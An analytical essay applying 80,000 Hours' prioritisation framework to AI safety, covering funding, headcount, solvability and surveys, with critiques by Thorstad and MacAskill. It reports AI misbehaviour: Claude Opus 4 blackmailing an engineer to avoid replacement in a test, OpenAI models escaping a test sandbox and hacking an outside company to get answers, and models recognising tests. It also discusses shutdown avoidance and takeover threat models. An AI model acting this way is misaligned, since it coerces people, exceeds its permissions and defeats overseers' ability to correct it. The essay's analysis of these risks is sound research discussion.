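Neglectedness ought to be the easiest factor to estimate, since it only requires counting the people who work on a problem. Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (January 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 full-time workers to 400. The charity now estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, drawing on a September 2025 count by Stephen McAleese, who found roughly 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. McAleese counted staff at organisations known for AI safety, which leaves out researchers who do similar work elsewhere.

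More recent staff figures are vague. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment alone. The charity had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but had not published them when Todd wrote. A scorer could therefore defend anything from about 4 to 6 points.

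Funding is better documented and has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and August alone accounted for $352 million.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with $0.57 billion for 2025. These totals are rough: some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, several of the 2026 figures are targets, and the OpenAI Foundation, listed at $250 million, had not yet published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI. The bulletin also omits most of what governments and AI companies spend. Still, it is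 clear enough that funding is rising. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Irving's non-profit Resolution is nearly as large as everything Coefficient committed in this area in 2024.

On 80,000 Hours' scale, $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness and $10 billion scores 2, so $1.85 billion scores about 3.5, a full point below the 2025 total. When a problem absorbs several kinds of resource, the charity's rule is to use whichever gives the lowest score, because that is where most of the resources are. (Its own illustration mistakenly gives 4 points to a problem with $10 billion a year.) AI safety receives over $1 billion a year, so it scores below 4 even if only 1,000 people work on it. The higher total in the table above therefore breaks the rule, and 28 should be about 25.5.

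The $1.85 billion covers more than alignment. For alignment and control alone, 80,000 Hours uses an upper estimate of $1 billion, which scores 4 and gives a total of 26. For a workforce of 1,000, that comes to $1 million per person, which is oddly high. The spending estimate may be too high, the headcount may be too low, or much of the money may pay for computing power. The money may also not have turned into jobs yet, in which case the score could greatly understate the value of another skilled researcher and somewhat overstate that of another dollar.

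The field is still small compared with global health, since its $1.85 billion is around 0.6% of the $300 billion that the charity's framework gives for that cause. But it could receive far more. The technology news site TNW reported a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Paying out a tenth of that each year would produce $37 billion in new giving across all causes. If a tenth of that giving went to AI safety, spending on it would triple and its score would fall by another point. The later score matters more than today's to a student who will finish training in four years.

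### Whether more work would solve more of the problem

Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes try to prevent it. 80,000 Hours nevertheless uses it as an example of a problem that may be a poor choice, because many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

Evidence of solvability can be concrete. 80,000 Hours describes a campaign to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It cost about $85 million over ten years, won over hundreds of companies and has kept about a billion hens out of cages, at roughly nine cents a hen. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI safety, because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent hasn't happened. 80,000 Hours accepts that progress on AI risk is much harder to detect than progress on global health, pandemics or factory farming.

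Researchers can test ideas cheaply on existing models. In one of Anthropic's experiments, its model Claude Opus 4 had access to emails indicating that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It used the affair to blackmail the engineer in 90% of cases, even though Anthropic had trained it extensively to be honest and harmless. Researchers can try to fix a failure they can produce on demand, so this result is mildly encouraging about solvability, but it is also evidence that the existing training had not worked. A fix that stops the blackmail in tests might only teach a model to recognise tests, which newer models do increasingly well.

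How much extra research would help depends on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree radically. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that alignment is basically impossible with the current approach to AI, in which case doubling the research would solve almost nothing. Others, often employees of AI companies, expect to deal with the problem in the normal course of building the systems. Extra research would add little if they are right, since the companies would have done it anyway. Alignment research scores well only if a solution exists but needs more work than the companies would do on their own. Most people in AI safety are betting on this middle view, which is reasonable, but an outsider who is unsure which view is correct should give alignment a lower solvability score than someone who is sure of the middle one.

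Safety work can also do harm, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warned. Models trained only on text from the internet often give crazy answers. Training them on people's ratings, the main alignment method of 2023, made them both better behaved and more useful to customers. Useful products attract the investment that pays for more powerful models, so some of the work counted as safety has probably sped up AI development, though it is hard to say by how much.

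The solvability scale cannot directly score work that makes the problem worse. Its lowest score, zero, still means that doubling the work would solve 0.01% of the problem, and the scale is logarithmic, so it has no scores for negative numbers. A scorer has to average the good and bad outcomes first. Suppose doubling the work has a 60% chance of solving a tenth of the problem and a 40% chance of making it a tenth worse. On average it solves 2% of the problem, which scores 4.6, whereas certainly solving a tenth would score 6. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, which has no score either. These odds are invented, and reliable ones would be hard to get.

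### MacAskill's case for less crowded AI problems

William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, thinks the next person should often work on a problem other than AI safety. His *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists several that get little attention, including coups carried out with AI, mass persuasion by AI, the rights and welfare of AI systems, and who governs outer space. He argues that people who move into such areas are "generally more valuable than marginal technical safety or safety-related governance work".

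He thinks these problems together are at least as big as technical alignment and the risk of engineered pandemics. They are also far more neglected. Technical safety has training fellowships and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. People who campaign publicly about AI earn much less and get a lot more hate.

Under the formula, someone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger could still do more good by working to prevent the use of AI to concentrate power. Suppose 30 people work on that problem and 1,000 work on alignment and control. If the two problems were equally solvable and concentration of power were a tenth as large, the next person would do about three times as much good working on concentration of power as on alignment and control.

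The claim that these areas are equally solvable is the doubtful part. MacAskill's biggest worry is that they don't yet have the organisations and fellowships to absorb many people. He expects most interested people to follow other careers for now and switch later. He also concedes that his argument may look very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, although he reports that several people more worried about takeover than he is agree with him to some degree. Similarly, 80,000 Hours thinks working on power grabs might matter more than working on AI takeover, but that power grabs might add little danger if people dealt adequately with the other problems on its list.

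MacAskill's view, if right, most weakens the claim that *alignment* is the best problem for the next person to work on. Preventing AI-assisted coups is still AI safety in the broad sense, since a coup is a misuse of AI, but protecting the welfare of AI systems is not.

### When the terms don't cancel

The terms in the formula cancel only if "the problem" is the same in all three fractions. Scorers can change the definition when they count the people working on the problem or when they judge its solvability. Suppose loss of control makes up a third of the total danger from AI. A scorer who uses the total danger for scale but judges solvability by progress in alignment will overstate the value of alignment work threefold.

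Returns may not diminish smoothly either. A reader commenting on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) described a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. At a budget of $1 million a year, doubling the money pays for another 0.1% of the work, so the drug scores 2 for solvability and 10 for neglectedness. At $10 million, doubling pays for another 1%, so it scores 4 and 8, for the same total of 12. The formula still works, but neglectedness no longer helps donors decide where to give, because each dollar buys the same progress however many others have contributed. And if a half-developed drug cures nobody, the value of a dollar depends on whether somebody eventually pays for the rest.

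AI safety probably contains work of both sorts. 80,000 Hours hopes to combine many small safety improvements that would each reduce the risk a bit, and the smooth curve seems about right for those. A safeguard that only works if every leading company adopts it is more like the drug. In a new area, the tenth person may be more useful than the second, because by then there is a team to join. 80,000 Hours allows for increasing returns at very small scales but thinks they are the exception. If they are more common than it thinks, it overrates the most neglected problems most.

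### The optimizer's curse

Even a scorer who avoids all these mistakes, and whose estimates are right on average, will tend to overrate whichever problem ranks first. Each estimate contains some error, and the highest one is likely to have erred upward. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose ten problems are equally good to work on, and a scorer estimates each one with independent errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of the errors' typical size) above the truth. With a hundred problems, the excess rises to about 2.5 standard deviations.

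A standard deviation of two of the charity's points is plausible for a total score, since errors of only about a factor of four in each of the three inputs would produce it. The winner's score would then be about three points too high, making the problem look about 35 times better than it is. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten would average just over six points, or a factor of more than a thousand. AI's lead over health in poor countries was about that large in 2016, when they were the top and bottom of a list of ten.

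This makes a thousandfold lead on such uncertain scores weaker evidence than it sounds, but it doesn't show that the ten areas were equally good. Part of AI's lead came from how few people worked on it and how little money it received, and the difference from global health was far too large to be a counting error.

The usual remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, and to pull the uncertain ones hardest. For example, problems might typically score 22, with true scores varying around this by a standard deviation of two. AI safety gets an estimate of 28, with a standard error of three because its solvability is so unclear. A better-understood problem gets 27, with a standard error of one. The standard correction lowers AI safety to about 23.8 and the other problem to 26, so the other problem now ranks higher. If the error for AI safety were small enough, the order would stay the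 same, so the correction doesn't automatically count against AI safety. It makes the ranking depend partly on the quality of the evidence, which a plain sum of scores leaves out.

80,000 Hours calls this tendency regression to the mean and gives it as one reason for settling on a lead of 100 times instead of something larger. It also points out that the three factors tend to offset each other, since the biggest and most neglected problems are often the hardest to solve.

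### AI against engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics are a closer rival to AI than global health is. In its 2026 guide, the charity lists them third and describes its top three problems as "nearly tied".

The newest spending figures make that tie look even closer. AI safety spending is $1.85 billion a year. The guide puts spending on catastrophic pandemics at up to $10 billion, which would make AI safety about five times as neglected. But the 80,000 Hours ranking page puts pandemic spending at $1–2 billion, and by that figure AI safety is not clearly more neglected.

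Solvability seems to favour pandemics. The charity calls them "an unusually solvable problem" and wants specific measures: testing waste water for any genetic material that is multiplying, stockpiling protective equipment for essential workers, and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Nobody has a comparable list for controlling a superintelligence. So if AI safety deserves to rank first by a clear margin, that has to be because of its scale.

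## How much is at stake if advanced AI goes wrong

The argument that AI safety outranks other problems on scale has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming, perhaps soon.
2. The people who build it may fail to control it.
3. That failure could be permanent.
4. The loss would be vast, because it could include everyone alive and every later generation.

The expected loss depends on how likely it is that the first three premises all hold. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the combined probability is 51%, compared with 12.5% if they give each a 50% chance. Fairly mild disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to a fourfold difference in how likely people think the danger is.

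### The case for the premises

80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* supports the first premise largely with an economic argument. A company would pay a great deal for an AI chief executive that could pursue profits over several years, so developers have strong reasons to build systems with long-term goals, a good understanding of their own situation and superhuman abilities.

Progress in 2026 made this premise much harder to deny. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time. Its result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was less reliable than earlier ones because enough suitable tasks are hard to find for a model that capable. Straight after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should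 we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman was leaving partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing, presumably because AI was taking it over.

AI is especially well suited to mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving said the largest uncertainty was whether models would stay much better at these tasks than at ones that need judgement and long-term planning. He thinks people overstate this obstacle, because planning skills learned on proofs and code should partly carry over to other work. But he accepts that superintelligence could take another 10 to 20 years.

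The evidence for the second premise is more mixed. Developers train a model and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. In 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke out of their isolated computing environment and hacked into an outside company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to escape. The incident shows that controls can fail, but the models were apparently trying to get the answers to the test, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has seen no substantial evidence of AI systems systematically trying to undermine human control.

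Irving worries about what happens when models become better than their supervisors. His team at Google DeepMind had a model that answered factual questions without making racist remarks. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still behaved properly on the questions but readily wrote horrible poems about racism. All the evidence about alignment comes from models still below human level in important respects, so he doubts that anyone can count on good behaviour carrying over to a superintelligence. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment, go further. In *The Problem* (2024), they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

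80,000 Hours calls the loss of control "a one-way transition" because people would have no way to take power back from vastly more capable systems. Irving says that when developers produce a weak model, they notice and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might leave nobody able to do so.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for *Time*, Irving (2026) wrote that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents. Companies deliberately train their models in very similar skills. This is a good reason to expect that future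 systems will be able to kill everyone, but we can infer little from it about whether they would.

Irving doesn't claim that his 50% is precise. He uses it to convey that several basic debates about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. Open debates don't by themselves support an even chance, since someone who gave each of the first three premises a 50% chance would get 12.5%. But a pause could be right at a much lower probability than 50%. 80,000 Hours calls the case for extreme risk "strong but not decisive", and thinks that even a 1% chance of extinction would deserve serious attention.

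### Counting only people alive today

About 8 billion people are alive now, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

This is where 80,000 Hours got its figure of 8,000 lives per worker.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, makes the same calculation with a larger reduction in risk. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Until recently he worried more about climate change, and he is still unsure how worried to be about AI. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because the stakes are high enough that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

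Tsimerman's 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 5% risk would fall only to 4.995%, and the expected saving would be 400,000 lives. He also assumes the reduction is possible, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve it, and he admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

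The figure of 8,000 also depends on the danger being close. A catastrophe in 2030 would kill nearly everyone alive today, but by 2100 most of them will have died of something else. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2080s should use a much smaller number, unless they also count people who haven't been born yet.

### Adding future generations

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. If only present people count, the second war is barely worse, since it kills about 8 billion people instead of 7.9 billion. Parfit thought the second war was many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives.

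The number of future lives at stake depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last. The next table is based on a guess of 10 billion births per century and gives every future life the same weight as a present one.

| How long humanity lasts if it avoids extinction now | Future lives | Lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | Not counted | 8,000 |
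| 100 years | 10 billion | 18,000 |
| 1,000 years | 100 billion | 108,000 |
| 1 million years | 100 trillion | 100 million |
| 1 billion years | 100 quadrillion | 100 billion |

In the last row, a person who lowers the risk by one in a million does more good than someone who saves everybody now alive. Numbers like that lead some philosophers to think reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than fighting poverty or disease. Many readers will reject this result on moral grounds, which a later section discusses. But the table also depends on the factual assumption that humanity is certain to last a million or a billion years if it survives advanced AI.

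### Why high risk makes the future smaller

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He supposes that existential risk is high and that future people count as much as present people. He argues that, under these assumptions, high risk tends to *weaken* the case for assigning astronomical value to reducing it.

Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and in every century humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of also surviving the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

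v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the value of the cut is:

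fr × v/r = fv

The risk level, r, cancels out because when the risk is higher, cutting it by a given fraction lowers the chance of extinction by more, but humanity will probably not last as long if it survives. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether it falls from 20% to 18% or from 1% to 0.9%. Removing this century's risk altogether would be worth one century, which is an enormous amount but far less than the values at the bottom of the table.

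The same reasoning changes the figures for a one-in-a-million cut in risk. That cut is a fixed amount of probability, so it is worth a millionth of v/r. With 10 billion lives in a century and a constant risk of 20% per century, it saves 50,000 lives in expectation, roughly six times the figure for present people alone. With a constant risk of 0.1%, it saves 10 million. So if risk stays constant, the higher someone thinks it is, the less they should value a cut of that size.

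*High risk, low reward* includes several attempts to defend the larger estimates. Future centuries might be better or more populous than this one. If their value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Thorstad also supposes that an action could lower the risk by 10% in every future century, but at 20% risk even that is worth only five-ninths of a century. Growth matters far more when risk is low. With a 0.2% risk, the 4.5 centuries become nearly 50,000, but this doesn't help someone who thinks risk is high.

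### Whether the danger will pass

The best reply is that risk is high now and will later fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation is able to destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. Thorstad agrees that a later fall in risk could restore the astronomical value, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

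Suppose humanity faces risk r for N centuries and a much lower risk, s, in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed fv. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, a 10% cut this century has the following value:

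| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to work hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

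For AI, the dangerous period might be even shorter than two centuries. If it ends within this century and the later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth 20v under the formula. Higher estimates of current risk also strengthen the case for action again, because the same proportional cut would be worth only 2v if the risk this century were 2% instead of 20%. The value of reducing AI risk therefore depends heavily on whether humanity would be safe after surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

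Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk enough. For example, a united world would take more care than rival nations that each count only their own citizens. But many countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting would multiply what they have at stake by at most twenty, and the argument needs a much larger change.

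Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic argument for a time of perils. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society spends an increasing share of its wealth on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the idea, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the risks that worry people most come from technology. He also objects that real countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to take over the Earth.

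Thorstad sets aside the reply that matters most here, that AI itself might end the time of perils. A well-aligned superintelligence might prevent wars, catch new pathogens early and keep anyone from building a dangerous rival. He mentions the idea in a footnote and says that it raises too many questions for one paper. The idea is hard to assess. An authority that could prevent every catastrophe would have the kind of power that 80,000 Hours fears a small group might seize, so ending the time of perils this way could create a new danger.

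Still, an unproven hypothesis can greatly raise the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20% and a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% cut is then worth about 1.7v, seventeen times what it's worth under the constant-risk model, and nearly all of that comes from the 1%. Thorstad would need to show that a short time of perils is extremely unlikely to bring the value back down to about fv, and he argues only that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe in one. His algebra does show that a high risk and a potentially huge future aren't enough to make risk reduction astronomically valuable, so anyone who claims it is also has to explain why the future would be safe.

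### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

Thorstad's more recent paper bears on the second premise, that people may lose control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes as his target a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
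2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad questions the support for the claims that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power. Both claims usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as money, computing power and their own survival. He points out that power could be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. He adds that agents could pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity, whereas Carlsmith's argument needs AI systems that would go that far. Money would help Thorstad achieve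 many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

People who expect such systems often point to training that has gone wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Real failures have been smaller, such as an AI agent that had learned to open chests with keys but went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand much better what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence, since an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show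 what a system would do with real power. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the engineer in Anthropic's test despite extensive training in harmlessness.

Thorstad is more convincing about the mathematical version of the argument. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues considered an agent that can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state forever, or move into a room where it can reach several states. If you shuffle any set of rewards among the states, the highest reward is more likely to land in the room than on shutdown, because the room has more states. In this sense, the best policy for "most" reward functions is to avoid shutdown.

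Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that shuffling rewards reveals little about the goals that training produces. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He also imagines adding "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, so developers could easily make them safe by adding it. If a clever agent would see through the trick, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

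80,000 Hours agrees that even very intelligent people seldom seek extreme power, but attributes this partly to their circumstances. People are roughly evenly matched and gain a lot from cooperating, whereas an AI system might be far more capable than everyone else and might not need them. The charity also distinguishes understanding morality from wanting to act on it. A historian can understand how slave owners justified themselves without agreeing with them, and an AI system with an excellent grasp of human morality could use that understanding to deceive people.

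Irving argues that gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of carrying out any plan well, so a company that improves its models' planning also strengthens some of the behaviour that would make misalignment dangerous. This supports the moderate claim that capable systems will pursue some power, which Thorstad has less reason to dispute. The answer from 80,000 Hours bears on the extreme claim, but it mostly removes a reason to feel reassured. It doesn't show that AI systems would lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks.

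Even a system that sought power might not get it. Irving gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader watched members come and go from the chamber and called votes when the numbers favoured him. Irving blames a badly designed game in which Johnson had no equally skilled opponent. Such a rival could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. Irving hopes a better-designed training process could similarly set AI systems against each other.

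If Thorstad is right, the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would seek catastrophic amounts of power. They still might, so readers have to judge how far to lower the probability. Lowering it tenfold would take two points off the scale score for loss of control. 80,000 Hours considers its top three problems nearly tied, so this would probably put loss of control below engineered pandemics. The danger of people using AI to seize power or design a pathogen would be unaffected, because neither requires an AI system with goals of its own. AI safety as a whole would therefore fall less than alignment. Thorstad concludes that poverty, global health and climate change may deserve relatively more attention, and that governments should have a stronger argument before giving so much attention to existential risk from AI.

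Some critics of the power-seeking argument still take the risk seriously. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, for example, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. If such a takeover would kill everyone, a 1% chance of it means about 80 million deaths in expectation.

### Setting future generations aside

Even if only people alive today count, a one-in-a-million reduction in the near-term risk that all 8 billion of them die saves 8,000 lives in expectation. This figure doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, so Thorstad's algebra doesn't affect it. He accepts that some work on existential risk might be worth its cost purely for the sake of people alive now. But his doubts about power-seeking still apply in full, because they concern the probability that those people will die.

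If only people alive today count, AI's stakes exceed those of other disasters by much less. A pandemic that killed 800 million people would be a tenth as bad as extinction, so preventing it would be just as important if it were ten times as likely. Permanence also matters less, because a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years is hardly worse for people alive today than one that lasts eighty.

The potential benefits of AI complicate the case for slowing it down. Irving wants a pause, but he also thinks that an aligned superintelligence could bring solutions to ageing within years or decades. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would have to lower the risk of extinction by as much as 0.75 percentage points to make up for the lives lost. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, as Irving does, could easily believe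 that a year of extra research would achieve this, but for someone who puts it at 1%, the year would have to remove three quarters of the risk.

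## What surveys and forecasts show about expert opinion

Irving's 50% and Belrose and Pope's 1% are personal judgements, and a reader can find an expert for almost any figure in between. Surveys show how common each view is, but most of them were about how dangerous AI is, which only partly determines where AI safety ranks among the world's problems.

### Important, but not more valuable to work on

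In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran it between 5 and 24 October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at one of six leading AI venues and made up 15% of the people contacted.

Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, who warned that a highly capable AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is roughly the alignment problem. When asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, 41% said it was a very important problem and 13% said it was among the most important in the field. A majority (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

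Three months earlier, OpenAI had called alignment one of the most important unsolved technical problems of our time. Anyone who agreed should have picked the top answer, but only 13% of respondents did. A problem that is among the most important across all technical fields must also be among the most important in AI. The comparison is rough because Russell's argument isn't identical to the problem OpenAI described, but most AI researchers probably didn't share OpenAI's view.

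The survey didn't cover why people who found the problem important saw no special value in working on it. One reason may be the problem's difficulty, since an extra researcher achieves less when progress is slow. Many may also have felt that the work could wait, because the respondents' combined forecast didn't give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task until 2047.

Another question came closer to measuring marginal value. Of 1,329 respondents, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time, up from 49% in 2016. They didn't have to say what should get less priority, and they were judging the level of 2023, well before annual funding rose to about $1.85 billion. The paper's preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), includes policy work on maximising AI's public benefits among its examples of safety research. Opinion was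 split on the pace of AI, with 35% saying they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if progress slowed down and 38% if it sped up.

These answers are now three years old. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that the results of a 2024 wave were "coming soon", but none had appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

### A researcher's greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed survey responses from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% incorrect or inappropriate use, 9% misinformation and 7% the loss of jobs.

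The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. With 51 categories, even the most common worry reached only 11%, and existential risk came sixteenth. Alignment and control had a separate category, with 4%. Smaller categories covered unspecified fears about safety, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these total at most 12%, because one answer could count in up to three categories. AI safety in the broad sense also covers malicious use, which would bring the total to up to 23%.

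A bigger problem with using the 3% to judge priorities is that people can take a risk seriously without naming it as their top worry. Few homeowners would say fire is what worries them most about their house, because they deal with the damp and the mortgage every day, but most still insure against it.

The AI Impacts respondents seem to have thought similarly about AI. When they rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals ranked only seventh by the share who chose "extreme". Yet 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. Many researchers apparently consider extinction a real possibility but worry more about something else, so the two surveys contradict each other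 less than their headlines suggest.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and excludes other ways of framing risk. They also point out that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They are right, and AI Impacts agrees, that expertise in building AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Their complaint about diversity is weaker, because the AI Impacts paper shows how widely the answers varied and also covers everyday harms.

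Grace replies that the researchers' guesses are unreliable but still show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. Grace also points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median estimate of 5% as everyone else. The result is therefore unlikely to come from worried people signing up in large numbers. The London team's survey is more vulnerable to this bias. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed responses from only about 4% of the people it invited.

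The London team concludes that policymakers should deal with harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That is also a claim about priorities, and a list of people's worries can't establish it any more than a list of extinction estimates could establish the opposite. The answers also varied with expectations about AI. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

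### Catastrophes far smaller than extinction

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to rank risks from AI. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people the team invited through channels it could track, 20% completed the survey. The other participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks.

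For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur within five years. Assuming no new measures against the risks of AI, they gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems with skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm. The average chance of catastrophe was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the concentration of power. The margins of error overlap so much that the order of these three risks means little.

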